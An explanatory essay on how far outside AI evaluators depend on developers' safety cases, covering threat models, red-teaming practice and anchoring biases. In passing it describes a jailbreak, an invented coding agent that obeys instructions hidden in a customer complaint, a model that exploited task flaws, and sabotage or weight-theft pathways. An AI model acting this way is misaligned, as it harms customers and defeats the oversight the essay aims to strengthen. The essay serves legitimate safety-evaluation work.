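# How independent are outside adversarial evaluations of AI from the developer's own safety case?

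## What is a safety case, and what would it mean to evaluate a system independently of it?

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use in a stated setting. Operators of nuclear plants, railways and offshore oil installations have written safety cases for decades. Frontier AI developers, the companies that build the most capable AI systems, have recently begun to write similar documents about their own models and invite outsiders to check the result. Some outsiders read the argument and comment on it, while others attack the model to find where it fails.

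The value of such a check depends partly on how independent the outsider is. Money is the obvious concern, but an evaluator can also depend on the company's choice of which dangers to consider. A company makes that choice when it writes a safety case. An evaluator who starts from the company's list may test every item thoroughly and never look at a danger the company left out.

### The parts of a safety case

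Suppose a company sells a chemistry tutor, a chatbot for pupils aged 16 to 18 who log in through their schools. Sooner or later a pupil will ask it how to make a bomb. So before launch the company writes a small safety case (the example and its numbers are invented):

- Top claim: pupils who use the tutor through a school account will not get practical help with making explosives.
  - Sub-claim 1: a filter blocks requests for such help. Evidence: the company's testers wrote 2,000 requests, and the filter blocked 1,990.
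  - Sub-claim 2: when a request slips past the filter, a member of staff notices within an hour and closes the account. Evidence: during a month's trial the company planted 40 such conversations, and staff caught all 40 in time.

The argument connects the two test results to the company's safety claim. A pupil would need answers to many questions before having anything usable. The filter misses about one question in 200, and the account is closed within an hour of the first miss, so the pupil would probably lose access before getting enough answers. Without this reasoning, the test results don't establish the claim.

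Now someone notices that the testers wrote all 2,000 requests in English, while the tutor also answers in Polish. This is a defeater, which is a specific reason to doubt a claim or a step of the argument in a safety case. It removes the grounds for believing sub-claim 1 about pupils who write in Polish until the company repeats the test in Polish or switches the language off. It does not show that any pupil can get a recipe.

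*Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) names four components of a safety case: objectives, arguments, evidence and scope. The objective defines "safe enough", and the scope sets the conditions under which the argument holds, so opening an AI tutor to the general public would require a new case. The developer bears the burden of proof, since the system counts as unsafe until the argument is convincing. A safety case can include plenty of data and still lack an argument connecting it to the objective. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) cites a published AI framework that bases its claim that a system poses no risk of novel cyberattack directly on evidence, with no reasoning in between.

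For a frontier model, Buhl and colleagues sketch a similar case on a larger scale. The objective is to keep the chance that the model causes an event with 1,000 or more deaths below one in ten million per year. The argument is that the model could not cause serious harm even if it tried, and to support it the developer must show that the model lacks a set of dangerous capabilities. Their evidence includes a report by external red-teamers, who are people assigned to attack a system or plan to find its weaknesses. In this sketch, the external red-teaming is therefore part of the developer's own safety case.

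The British government's AI Security Institute (AISI) calls a red team's failure to break a safety measure "negative evidence". It says such evidence needs a separate argument that the search was reliable, for instance that the red team had good incentives and enough skill. The argument should also cover where the team searched, because a skilled, well-motivated team can still look in the wrong place.

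### How AI developers came to write them

Feakins and colleagues date the first formal safety cases to the British nuclear industry in 1965. In energy, petrochemicals and transport, assurance had traditionally meant following design rules. Buhl and colleagues recount that after a series of accidents between the 1960s and the 1980s, critics objected that these rules gave developers little reason to examine the safety of their own systems as a whole. Safety cases required developers to do this. Buhl and colleagues think the approach suits AI for a similar reason: AI systems are new and change fast, so a regulator would struggle to write rules that reliably keep them safe.

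This gives the developer a good deal of discretion, since whoever writes the argument also chooses the hazards it addresses. Feakins and colleagues ask who should choose them if regulators are to evaluate safety cases.

Anthropic published the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023. It was the first company to publish such a policy, according to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*. These policies cover a whole company, whereas a safety case covers one system, but they soon began to include arguments about individual systems. By 2024, as AISI noted, Anthropic's plans for more capable models included "affirmative cases", and Google DeepMind's included a safety case with red-team validation.

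The first finished document of this kind appeared in October 2025. In *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report*, Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025) concluded that the risk of Claude Opus 4's autonomous actions contributing to a later catastrophe was very low, but not fully negligible. Anthropic then promised similar reports for all future frontier models clearly more capable than Claude Opus 4.5, and in February 2026 it rewrote its policy around regular Risk Reports, according to Anthropic's (2026) history of the policy. The law now gives developers another reason to put their safety practices in writing. In May, OpenAI (2026) published a governance framework, a company-wide document rather than a safety case, to explain how its practices align with California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act and the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI.

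Bowman and colleagues called their document a "risk report" rather than a "safety case" because they were describing the level of risk as they saw it, and didn't want to suggest that they had proved a level fixed in advance. *Lessons Learned from the First Misalignment Safety Case* (Bowman, 2025) adds that in older industries the term "safety case" implies rigorous methods based on decades of experience and failure statistics, and that AI safety has nothing comparable yet.

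Under the current version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (version 3.4, 2026), a Risk Report can differ more from a safety case. It may concede that a model poses significant risk in absolute terms and explain why the benefits justify it, whereas a full safety case has to conclude that the system is safe enough. Redwood Research's *Focus transparency on risk reports, not safety cases* uses "risk report" in yet another sense, to mean a compilation of the evidence for and against danger that need not commit to any particular level of risk. The essay raises concerns about how arguing for safety affects the people who do it.

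In practice, developers' reports have stayed close to safety cases. In its report on Claude Opus 4.6, for example, Anthropic argues that the model does not pose a significant risk of this kind. Whether a document is called a report or a safety case matters little for judging outsiders' independence. Either is a developer's case, a document in which a developer argues that its system's risk is acceptable.

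### Threat models and risk pathways

A threat model describes who or what could cause harm, with what abilities and access, by what route and to what end. The tutor company's threat model, even if it never wrote one down, was a curious or malicious pupil with a school account and no special skill who types questions in order to build a bomb. Feakins and colleagues observe that safety engineers have a near equivalent in the "hazardous event", an event that can cause harm.

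A risk pathway is one sequence of events that leads from a system's use to a defined harm, and a single threat model usually contains many. In the tutor's case, a pupil might get past the filter by rephrasing a blocked question in Polish, then collect the rest of the recipe by morning because nobody on the night shift reads Polish.

Anthropic built its sabotage reports around pathways, which it described as "intermediate unwanted outcomes" that set up a later catastrophe (quoted in METR, 2026). The report on Opus 4 covered nine, including ones in which the model tampers with the results of safety experiments, steals its own weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), or sabotages decisions inside a government. Each pathway got a couple of pages of argument. According to Bowman, the team kept refining the list until it felt reasonably confident that ruling out those nine meant ruling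 out sabotage more broadly.

The conclusion depends heavily on that last step, because all nine arguments could be sound and the conclusion still fail if there were a tenth pathway that none of them addresses. Some omissions are deliberate and disclosed. In the Opus 4.6 report, for example, Anthropic left out threats in which people intentionally do harm. That isn't improper, since every document has to limit its scope, but a reviewer who adopts the same scope also accepts the developer's choice of what to leave out.

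An external evaluator is a person or organization outside the developer that tests the developer's systems or reviews its claims. The term only partly overlaps with "red team", since many red teams consist of the developer's own staff and some external evaluators work entirely from documents.

### Four kinds of independence

When an evaluator calls itself independent, it may mean any of several things, and they come apart easily.

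An evaluator can be independent of a developer in four ways, each a matter of degree. Independence of money and organisation means that the evaluator's income, career and personal ties do not depend on its verdict. Independence of access means that it can see and test what it needs, not just what the developer selects. Independence of publication means that it can publish its findings, including unwelcome ones, without the developer's consent. The fourth, which can be called threat-model independence, is the degree to which the evaluator chose which threats to consider independently of the developer's choice.

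In the chemistry tutor example, suppose the company asks a university group to examine the tutor. The group takes no payment and has no ties to the company. It gets the full safety case, the filter's code, the staff logs and unlimited use of the tutor, and its contract lets it publish whatever it likes. In two months of work, it finds the gap in Polish and two others, and shows that the night shift takes three hours to react. It publishes a severe report, and the company fixes all the problems.

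In the first week of term, a pupil asks the tutor how to get a stain out of a lab coat. The tutor recommends mixing bleach with an acid, which gives off chlorine gas. The filter lets the question through because it is harmless, and staff see no reason to close the account. The safety case concerned pupils who want to do harm, and the evaluators spent two months playing such pupils. Nobody asked how the tutor might harm a pupil who trusts it. The evaluators had the first three kinds of independence almost in full but lacked the fourth, which more money, access or freedom to publish would not have given them.

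Actual review terms can follow the same pattern. Anthropic's July 2026 policy covers the first three kinds in some detail. Reviewing organisations must have no financial interest in Anthropic, and the individuals involved must have no close personal relationship with anyone there. The Long-Term Benefit Trust, an oversight body, must approve the choice of reviewer. Reviewers receive the Risk Report with only the redactions that the law or the company's legal rights require, but the policy does not promise them access to the model. They may publish anything except confidential information, including complaints about Anthropic's conduct during the review.

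Anthropic, however, decides which catastrophic risks to assess, using its own criteria, which it sets out in the Risk Report. Under the policy, the reviewer addresses four subjects: whether the report contains enough information to assess "the identified risks", how strong its reasoning is, whether the reviewer disagrees with its key claims, and how to reduce the identified risks further. All four start from the report. A reviewer who believes that a serious threat is missing can say so, and can also comment on the overall level of risk, but isn't asked to search for missing threats.

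### What outside assessment is for

In *Third-Party Assessments* (August 2025), the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of frontier AI developers, sorts outside assessments by purpose: confirmation, robustness and supplementation. The scheme describes what member firms do or consider doing, and the Forum does not offer it as a standard. It is useful here because the three purposes differ in who chooses the threats.

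Confirmation means checking whether the developer did its own assessment properly. An assessor may rerun the developer's tests or examine whether a test measures what it should, such as whether questions about laboratory protocols capture the hard part of making a biological weapon. The assessor may also review the whole chain of reasoning from test results to conclusion, and the Forum puts safety case review in this category. All three approaches start from the developer's case by design. The Forum considers it a strength that reviewers work "within the developer's framework rather than proposing new approaches", because they can then find where the developer's methods overstate or understate risk. METR's earliest review of an Anthropic report, for which it worked from the company's drafts, was of this type (METR, 2025).

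A reviewer who is asked to confirm a safety case can still challenge it. The Frontier Model Forum wants reviewers independent enough to question embedded assumptions, and expects them to ask whether the developer's risk assessment covers threat scenarios comprehensively. A good reviewer of the tutor's case might have asked about accidents, but would first have had to notice that they were missing from a document about something else.

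Supplementation means providing skills or staff that the developer lacks, with less emphasis on judging its claims. The Forum considers outside specialists particularly important for designing threat models, so a biologist brought in this way may shape the developer's list of threats more than any later reviewer does. However, the developer decides which of the biologist's ideas to keep, and those become part of its own safety case.

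Robustness is the function closest to independence of threat model, and the two are easily confused. In a robustness assessment, assessors test claims about a model's safety using methods they develop and choose themselves. The Forum describes two forms. In open-ended assessment, an organisation brings its own tests. METR, for example, uses its task suites for autonomous work, and Apollo Research uses its techniques for detecting scheming, in which a model covertly pursues its own aims. In adversarial testing, people try to get round a model's safeguards as a malicious user would, for example by wearing down a refusal over many turns of conversation.

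The freedom to choose methods is a real gain, and it may extend to choosing which threats to test. The Forum says that open-ended assessments "test different hypotheses and probe different failure modes" from internal ones, and it wants assessors to have experience in threat modelling, but its definition doesn't require them to use that experience. It suggests that appropriate access for adversarial testers may include a list of known vulnerabilities, to avoid duplicated effort, and a clear taxonomy of acceptable and unacceptable content. Sharing both is sensible, but if the developer wrote the taxonomy, it has also decided what counts as a successful attack. A tester could invent a new way to deceive the chemistry tutor, use it to extract a recipe for explosives, and still be testing the one threat that the company had thought of.

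## How do red teams and outside evaluators decide which threats to test?

In real evaluations too, the developer often chooses the threat and leaves only the attack to the tester. CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, compares AI red-teaming to a bank that hires people to break into its own vault. If the bank worries about cat burglars, it may give the team lockpicks and rope. If it worries about a smooth talker who persuades an employee to open the vault, it may hand over personnel files. A team with lockpicks will learn little about the employees, and the bank may have a false sense of security.

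A threat model specifies the harm, the actor, the actor's abilities and access, and the route the actor would take to cause the harm. Someone must then turn it into a test and decide what result counts as a failure. Developers usually decide the harm and the access, while evaluators tend to have the most freedom in choosing the route.

### Harm and actor

The choice of harm determines which tests are in scope and which outputs count as bad. Developers often make this choice long before outside evaluators get involved. Under OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), the company tracks a dangerous capability if the risk is plausible, measurable, severe, "net new", and either instantaneous or irremediable. Three areas qualified: biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. OpenAI put several others, including long-range autonomy and undermining safeguards, on a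 research list while it worked on threat models for them. It moved persuasion out of the framework, to be handled through other policies. Requiring a risk to be measurable favours dangers for which somebody has already built a test.

Individual red-teaming exercises start in much the same way. Ahmad, Agarwal and colleagues (2024) explain in *OpenAI's Approach to External Red Teaming for AI Models and Systems* that OpenAI staff generally first decide what to test, since they have seen the early results and know what the model is likely to do. Outside experts then narrow or broaden those areas. OpenAI also picks the experts to suit its priorities, which included natural sciences, cybersecurity and power-seeking behaviour for GPT-4, and misinformation and bias for the image generator DALL-E 3. The choice of experts therefore partly determines which threats are tested, since chemists will probably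 find problems in chemistry.

For each area, Ahmad and colleagues recommend starting by asking "risks of what, to whom, posed by whom or what?" The answer to the last part, the actor, can change the whole exercise. CSET gives the example of an office assistant that reads and sends email. An attacker might hide instructions in a message to make the assistant send him confidential data. The assistant might also destroy part of the company's infrastructure on its own, while working for an employee who means no harm. A tool built to test for the attacker will not fully capture the danger to the employee. In practice, the developer often chooses the actor when it chooses the harm, because a category such as "misuse" already assumes a user with bad intentions.

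### Abilities and access

Evaluators have more say over how capable the hypothetical attacker is. OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) recommends matching the test to the adversary, so if a developer claims that its safeguards withstand experts, the evaluator should try the strongest credible attack within a stated budget. The test will understate the danger if the budget is too small and overstate it if the budget is too large. When AISI raised the budget in one of its cyber evaluations from 10 million to 100 million tokens (the units of text that a model processes), performance improved by up to 59%, and it was still rising at the highest budget AISI tried.

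Access means both what the imagined attacker can reach and what the tester can reach, and the developer controls what the tester can reach. Ahmad and colleagues compare the versions of a model that a company might give testers. Testing an early version without safeguards gives a first view of the model's capabilities but doesn't show how safe the finished product will be. Testing the released product does, but by then the public is already using it. A tester who gets only one of these versions can't investigate some threats.

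METR (2026) reports that, for its June 2026 evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI gave it access through an API (a connection for other software) to the final model and a "railfree" version, along with the model's raw reasoning, a setup guide, and updated answers to an earlier questionnaire. API access lets an evaluator study how a model responds to tasks the evaluator sets, but finding out how the model behaves among the company's own code and servers requires access to the company's internal records or systems.

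### Route, test and criterion of success

Testers' freedom to choose what they test depends on their instructions. Ahmad and colleagues report that when OpenAI wants to discover new risks, it often gives red-teamers open-ended instructions and lets them explore as they choose. In more structured exercises, it may specify the domains, the threat models and the format for reporting findings.

The makers of testing software also have some influence over which threats are tested. CSET examined 23 red-teaming resources, 18 of which could run tests directly on a model. Some are built around a particular kind of attack. NVIDIA's Garak, for example, concentrates on prompt injection, in which an attacker's text gets a model to disregard its earlier instructions. AISI's Inspect lets users choose what to test, but they must supply their own test data and write their own code. A team without programmers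 may therefore end up testing whatever threat the toolmaker chose.

Two guides published in 2026 tell evaluators how to choose a test. One is *Best Practice*, released in July by the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a group of nine governments and the European Union. *Best Practice* leaves the choice to evaluators, but says that before developing or running a test they should decide why they are testing and exactly what they want to measure, and acknowledge what they have left out. It deals with automated evaluations, mostly of capabilities, and assumes that evaluators will use existing tests. It does not cover red-teaming, agents that work through long tasks, or "propensity" tests of how a model is likely to behave, so evaluators who want to know whether a model would sabotage its developer will need other guidance.

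In a guide published in May, OpenAI asks evaluators to state first whether their claim is about what a model can do, how well a safeguard holds, or how one model compares with another, and then to choose a setup that suits that claim. A footnote leaves open how outsiders should evaluate misalignment, meaning a model's tendency to act against its developer's intentions.

AISI's test of the cyber safeguards on OpenAI's GPT-5.5, one of the guide's examples, shows how a developer and an outside evaluator can share decisions about what to test. OpenAI provided a set of malicious requests. AISI's experts then found a universal jailbreak, a single pattern of attack that got the model to produce forbidden content across those requests. They also used Codex, OpenAI's coding tool, to build software that kept the attack going over many turns. AISI simulated a highly capable attacker and found the method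 of attack itself, but the harms in this part of the test came from OpenAI's list.

The developer may also decide afterwards what counts as a failure. Ahmad and colleagues report that at the end of a campaign, OpenAI works out which findings its existing policies cover and whether those findings break them. If no policy applies, the company considers writing one or changing how the model should behave. Ahmad and colleagues acknowledge that red-teamers and companies can disagree about what is acceptable.

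An evaluator that scores its own tests has more control, and its judgement can change the result considerably. According to OpenAI, METR first estimated that GPT-5.4 could complete tasks that take a person about 13 hours. Human reviewers then found that in some runs the model had exploited a flaw in the task instead of doing the work. Once METR stopped counting those runs as successes, the estimate fell to about six hours.

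### Who chose the questions for OpenAI's embedded assessors

OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published in November 2026, announced agreements with four outside organisations to examine the company's models from the inside. OpenAI had already listed clearly defined and agreed requests among its principles for such work, according to Punto Informatico's *OpenAI permetterà la valutazione dei modelli a terze parti*. The four plans differ in how much freedom an agreed request leaves the evaluator.

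Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week review of the scope and quality of OpenAI's own alignment evaluations. Transluce can point out what those evaluations miss, but it starts with tests that OpenAI designed. Goodfire, which studies the internal workings of models, will help OpenAI monitor and debug its training. Goodfire's main audience is OpenAI's own researchers, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*.

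Apollo Research is investigating a narrower question, whether models try to subvert the mechanisms that keep them aligned and under control. thezvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, quotes the four claims that OpenAI says Apollo will assess: that training did not encourage subversion, that strong tests do not provoke it, that models have not attempted it during internal use, and that the reasoning behind it would be detectable. A developer would like to be able to make each of these claims in a safety case. But Apollo has also spent years studying subversion, and its *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) presents the investigation as Apollo's own goal, so we can't tell from the agreed questions alone which side thought of the threat.

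METR has the most freedom. In one of its two assessments, it will look for dangerous or unexpected behaviour that OpenAI's tests may have missed, and it can decide what to investigate and how, according to Infobae's *OpenAI incorporará investigadores externos para detectar si sus modelos de IA intentan* (2026). But Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) points to a footnote in which OpenAI concedes that the scope will be "less expansive" than METR had proposed in October.

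### The case for testing against the developer's specification

OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) lists several purposes for outside assessments, including validating safety claims and protecting against blind spots. Validation starts from the developer's claims, but blind spots are easier to find by starting from something else. Researchers disagree about which starting point should get more of a red team's time.

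In *A Red Teaming Roadmap Towards System-Level Safety*, Wang, Knight and colleagues (2025), who work at the AI data company Scale AI, argue for starting with the product's safety specification, the developer's account of what the product should and should not do. They note that people have no single definition of harmful output. Erotica, for instance, may be acceptable in a tool for aspiring novelists but not in one that teaches children maths. With a specification, testers know what counts as a breach and how to measure it, and the developer learns what to fix. Wang and colleagues consider this efficiency important because safety research gets far less money than work on capabilities.

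They also want red teams to simulate realistic attackers. A person who bombards a commercial chatbot with obviously malicious requests will probably lose the account, so a test shouldn't allow unlimited attempts. But someone with the model's weights can retrain it, and a test should account for that. They also want red teams to attack the whole product, including its tools and interface, because a safe model can become dangerous once it can run code or make payments. They cite a review of more than 200 safety evaluations that found most ignored the setting in which people use a model. Testers can therefore use a good product specification to find dangers that a general list of harms would miss.

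Testers who work from a specification also inherit its gaps, as the chemistry tutor's evaluators did with the stained lab coat. Wang and colleagues ask red teams to probe beyond the specification as well, pointing out that it can't cover threats that emerge after it was written. This is sensible advice, but a tester who follows it needs another source of ideas about harm.

The paper also presents the opposing view that researchers who care about AI's effects on society as a whole might adopt their own definition of harm, perhaps one based on an industry standard, and judge every product by it. Wang and colleagues reply that people disagree about what is harmful and that such results are harder to replicate. Their reply is fairly convincing for hate speech or political content, but much weaker for chlorine gas in a school laboratory, which anyone can recognise as harmful without a specification.

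Even with a clear specification, the resulting scores can be hard to interpret. Wang and colleagues imagine a red team that makes one brilliant attack, succeeds and stops, so it reports the model's failure rate as 100%. If the team had also tried 99 attacks that failed, it would have reported 1%, even though the model was equally vulnerable.

### The case for open-ended search

People who search without a fixed list can find problems that nobody had thought to include. Red-teamers testing GPT-4o's speech features found that the model sometimes unintentionally imitated the user's voice. Ahmad and colleagues use this as their example of a novel risk, and a tester checking only whether the model refused forbidden requests might easily have missed it. Red-teamers also found that GPT-4 could encode and decode text, which led OpenAI to study whether one model could encrypt a text for another to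 read.

Outsiders are useful in choosing which threats to test because they know different things from the developer's staff. NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) reports that their specialised knowledge helps them think of new ways to probe a system. A company that wants this benefit has to let them use that knowledge when choosing tests. A toxicologist assigned 50 questions about explosives, for example, may never ask about household cleaners.

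Ahmad and colleagues warn, however, that human red-teaming takes a lot of time and money, and that testers need more expertise as models improve. Two teams that choose their own tests may look for quite different threats, so a company can't easily compare their results to tell whether this year's model is safer than last year's. Testers can also look only for threats they can imagine, which is a serious limit if the developer picked them for their knowledge of dangers it already had in mind.

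Developers can combine the two approaches by turning discoveries into repeatable tests. For DALL-E 3, open-ended red-teaming exposed weaknesses involving misleading images, sexual content and self-harm. OpenAI took the testers' prompts in selected areas, had GPT-4 generate more like them, and used a GPT-4 classifier to check whether the system refused or rewrote the bad requests. It could then rerun these checks on later versions with little effort. But the tests covered only the areas OpenAI selected, so somebody still has to search for weaknesses outside them.

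### A coding agent and a billing system

Suppose a phone company lets an AI coding agent edit its billing software. The agent's developer claims that the agent does not covertly sabotage code. Two evaluators, Irene and Tomasz, each get a month with the agent and a copy of the software.

Irene starts from the developer's claim, in which the harm is hidden damage to the code, the actor is the agent, and the route is a flaw the agent plants on purpose. To give the agent a possible motive, she mentions in its instructions that the company will replace it with a rival product next month. She then gives it 200 ordinary jobs. She reads each change along with the agent's reasoning, and counts a failure only if the agent deliberately planted a flaw and tried to hide it. On job 61, the agent misreads a rule and charges tax twice when a customer changes plan. It describes the change openly, and nothing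 suggests that it meant to do harm, so Irene correctly records a pass under the terms of the claim.

Tomasz starts from the harm "customers are wrongly charged" and works backwards to its possible causes. The agent could have made a mistake, followed someone else's instruction to change the bill, or sabotaged it unprompted. He sets the same 200 jobs, then runs 300 fictitious accounts through the edited software. Comparing the bills with an accountant's figures reveals the double tax the same afternoon.

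He then asks who else can put text in front of the agent, and learns that it reads customers' complaints. So he writes a complaint and hides an instruction in the third paragraph to move the charges from this account to the one next to it. The agent obeys and reports that it has fixed an account error. This is the same kind of attack as the one in CSET's email example. The developer's claim gave Irene no particular reason to try it, because the claim is about the agent's own conduct and her threat model didn't include an outsider.

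| Route | Irene's tests, from "does not covertly sabotage code" | Tomasz's tests, from "customers are wrongly charged" |
|---|---|---|
| Honest error | Excluded, even if she sees the error | Caught if it affects a test account |
| Instructions planted by an outsider | Missed, unless she adds an outsider and counts obeying one as sabotage | Caught, because he asked who else could influence the agent |
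| Deliberate sabotage of bills | Caught if the agent's changes or reasoning give it away | Caught if it affects a test account |
| Deliberate sabotage that leaves bills correct | Caught if the agent's changes or reasoning give it away | Missed |

Tomasz's method also has gaps. If the agent planted a flaw that overcharged only customers who cancelled on 29 February, and none of his 300 accounts had cancelled that day, every bill would match the accountant's figures. Irene would be more likely to find the flaw because she reads the code and looks for signs of concealment. If the agent secretly copied customers' card numbers to an outside server, the bills would all be correct, so Tomasz would have no reason to look further.

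He could have avoided that last gap by starting with more than one harm. If the phone company had assigned him only "customers are wrongly charged", he would have inherited its view of what could go wrong, much as Irene inherited the developer's. An evaluator can instead list harms before reading the developer's case, then use the case to add tests such as Irene's search for concealment.

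## Why might reading the developer's case narrow an evaluator's view of the threats?

Psychologists have good evidence that reading the developer's case often changes an evaluator's own ideas, so it can matter whether the evaluator lists harms before or after reading it. Most of that evidence comes from auditors, fingerprint examiners and designers rather than people reviewing safety cases, so its value here depends on how closely their tasks resemble a review.

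Suppose a bank wants to put a chatbot on its website, and Amara, an evaluator, receives the developer's case for it. The case puts the chance of a major fraud at one in 1,000 per year, and she may anchor on that figure, keeping her own estimate close to it. She may look mainly for evidence that the fraud controls work. The case lists six ways to commit fraud with the chatbot, and she may not think of a seventh. The top claim is about fraud by customers, so she may leave out the bank's employees. She might do this deliberately, because her job is to check the claim, but the other effects could mislead her without her noticing.

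### Anchoring on the developer's numbers

Tversky and Kahneman (1974), in *Judgment under Uncertainty*, demonstrated anchoring with a wheel of fortune. Participants watched the wheel land on a number between 0 and 100, said whether the percentage of African countries in the United Nations was higher or lower than that number, and then estimated the percentage. The median estimate was 25 in the group that got a 10, and 45 in the group that got a 65. Rewarding people for accuracy did not reduce the effect.

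Researchers have repeated this kind of experiment many times, mostly with similar results. In the Many Labs project, Klein and colleagues (2014) put four anchoring questions to more than 6,000 people in 36 groups and found large effects. The evidence for anchoring of prices looks weaker. Maniadis, Tufano and List (2014) repeated a well-known experiment in which an arbitrary number had influenced how much money people wanted for listening to an unpleasant noise. They found a much smaller effect, which could have been due to chance.

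A developer's estimate contains information, unlike the arbitrary numbers used in some anchoring experiments, so an evaluator may have good reason to move her own estimate towards it. But she can't easily tell how much of the change comes from that information and how much from anchoring.

Professional experience doesn't remove the anchoring effect. In *Anchoring and adjustment in probabilistic inference in auditing*, Joyce and Biddle (1981) asked some auditors whether executives committed serious fraud at more than 10 in every 1,000 clients of the big accounting firms, and asked others the same question with 200 in place of 10. Auditors who started from 10 then gave estimates about a third as high as those who started from 200, according to *Heuristics in corporate decision making*. Bazerman, in *Judgment and Decision Making*, reports that the lower number roughly halves the estimates in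 his own classes, and that most people say the number had no influence on them. An evaluator's assurance that she ignored the developer's figure is therefore weak evidence that she did.

The auditors in Joyce and Biddle's study estimated how often a rare harm occurs in their own field, as a reviewer of a safety case might. But they had no evidence to examine, whereas a reviewer with a month of test results has more reason to move away from the anchor.

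Pike, Curtis and Chui (2013), in *How Does an Initial Expectation Bias Influence Auditors' Application and Performance*, studied a task closer to a real review. Auditors often check an account by working out what the figure should be and comparing it with what the client reports. Pike and colleagues gave 59 senior auditors the accounts of a company that had reported a gross profit of about $20 million, which was $1 million too high. They randomly chose which auditors saw the reported figure before making their own estimate. The average estimate was $19.7 million among the 31 who saw it beforehand and $18.1 million among the 28 who didn't.

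The true figure was about $19 million, so the auditors who worked without the client's number were not more accurate on average. But their estimates typically differed from the client's by $1.9 million, a gap that needed explaining, while the estimates of auditors who had seen the number differed by only about $0.8 million. The auditors who had seen the reported profit first rated its reasonableness at 6.5 on a scale from 1 to 10, and the others rated it at 4.3. Pike and colleagues point out that it is circular for an auditor to use the client's figure to form an expectation and then check the figure against that expectation. An evaluator who adjusts the developer's risk estimate slightly and then reports broad agreement with it may be making the same mistake.

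A developer's estimates may mislead an evaluator even when there are several of them. *Outside auditors should be wary of information provided by management, study shows* (Mccune, 2017) describes a University of Missouri experiment in which practising auditors estimated the cost of a fire at a fictional company. All received the same range of possible costs and a set of the company's own estimates, which companies commonly supply to show that they have considered other assumptions. The researchers found that information from management could still influence and mislead the auditors. A safety case with an optimistic and a pessimistic scenario might similarly reassure an evaluator, even if both scenarios leave out the same danger.

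Some developers describe risk in words rather than numbers, as Anthropic did when it called the sabotage risk from Claude Opus 4 very low but not fully negligible. Confident words can affect a professional's judgement. Management-Issues' *Pulling the wool over the auditors eyes* reports an experiment with 67 senior auditors, some of whom read statements from managers who were "absolutely certain". When the company was high-risk, those auditors relied more on the managers' explanations and chose fewer and less reliable tests. The researchers found no such effect for low-risk companies, a difference they had not expected.

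Anchoring can also make a long argument look stronger than it is. Tversky and Kahneman describe an experiment by Bar-Hillel in which people could bet on drawing a red marble from a bag that was half red, or on drawing red seven times in a row from a bag that was 90% red, with the marble put back each time. Most preferred the seven draws, although that bet had a 48% chance of winning and the single draw had a 50% chance. Tversky and Kahneman think people start from the 90% and don't adjust far enough. They expect people to underestimate the chance of failure in a complex system for the same reason, since the system may break down if any one of its essential parts fails.

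A safety argument often depends on several steps that must all hold. In *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases*, Barrett, Fox and colleagues (2025) examined one small fragment of a cyber safety case with seven such components, and calculated that 95% confidence in the fragment would require 99.3% confidence in each. An evaluator who is 95% sure of each of seven independent steps should be only about 70% sure of the conclusion, but a case that presents seven well-supported steps may leave her feeling 95% sure of the whole.

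### Looking for evidence that the case is right

In the second part of Pike and colleagues' experiment, both groups saw the reported profit and had to find out why it had risen by 15% since the previous year. They received five possible explanations and the results of an audit test for each. Two explanations were innocent, such as cheaper raw materials, and three were accounting errors. The correct explanation was that management had failed to update its standard costs, the planned costs used in its accounts.

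Of the auditors who had made their own estimate before seeing the client's figure, 54% found the correct explanation, compared with 13% of those who had seen the figure first. By this stage both groups had the same information, so they differed only in the order they had received it in.

Auditors who had seen the figure first also considered the innocent explanations more likely from the start, rating them 6.6 out of 10 on average, compared with 4.7 for the errors. The other group rated the two kinds about equally. Six of the auditors who had seen the figure first picked out the most informative test, but only two of them then identified the error. In the other group, 16 picked out the test and 14 of them identified the error.

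Pike and colleagues explain this with a theory called selective accessibility. People with a target figure in mind mostly recall knowledge that fits it, and that knowledge remains easy to recall when they make later decisions. They then look for support for explanations that would make the target reasonable, and give up on the alternatives too early. They may still appear diligent, since in earlier auditing experiments that Pike and colleagues review, auditors with biased estimates asked for additional information as often as the others did. A long list of questions to the developer is therefore weak evidence that an evaluator has avoided the bias.

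This experiment is probably the closest laboratory match to reviewing a safety case, since professionals were checking a claim from a party with an interest in the answer. But the problem had one correct solution and took hours at most. The experimenters also supplied all five explanations, whereas an evaluator looking for a missing threat has to think of it unaided. The results therefore don't show whether seeing the client's figure would have made the auditors think of fewer explanations by themselves.

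Fingerprint examiners have changed their conclusions after hearing someone else's. Dror, Charlton and Péron (2006), in *Contextual information renders experts vulnerable to making erroneous identifications*, tested five examiners with an average of 17 years' experience. Each had matched a pair of prints in a real investigation in 2000. About five years later, a colleague showed each examiner the same pair again but claimed it was the pair the FBI had wrongly matched in the Madrid train bombing case. The examiners had agreed to be tested at some point within the year but didn't know this was the test. They were told to ignore the background and look only at the prints.

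Only one examiner still considered the prints a match. Three now said they definitely did not match, and another said there was too little information to decide. Two other experts, who knew nothing of the story or the study, confirmed that all five pairs matched.

Five examiners are too few to establish how often this happens, and none of them re-examined their prints without the misleading story, so some may have changed their minds anyway. Later experiments have mostly found weaker effects. In one, six examiners re-examined prints from their own past cases and changed their decisions on only six of 48 occasions. The FBI story was also unusually powerful because in it, famous colleagues had made a humiliating mistake with those same prints. A developer's claim that its model is safe has much less authority, and a sensible evaluator expects it.

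### Staying with the listed pathways

A list of threats can also limit which other threats an evaluator thinks of. In the best-known experiments on this effect, which come from engineering, Jansson and Smith (1991) gave designers a problem and showed some of them a sample solution with faults in it. In one experiment, students had to design a disposable, spill-proof coffee cup without a straw or mouthpiece. The sample cup had both, and students who had seen it were more likely to include them despite the instructions, an effect Jansson and Smith called design fixation. These students produced about as many designs as the others, so they may not have noticed that the sample was limiting them.

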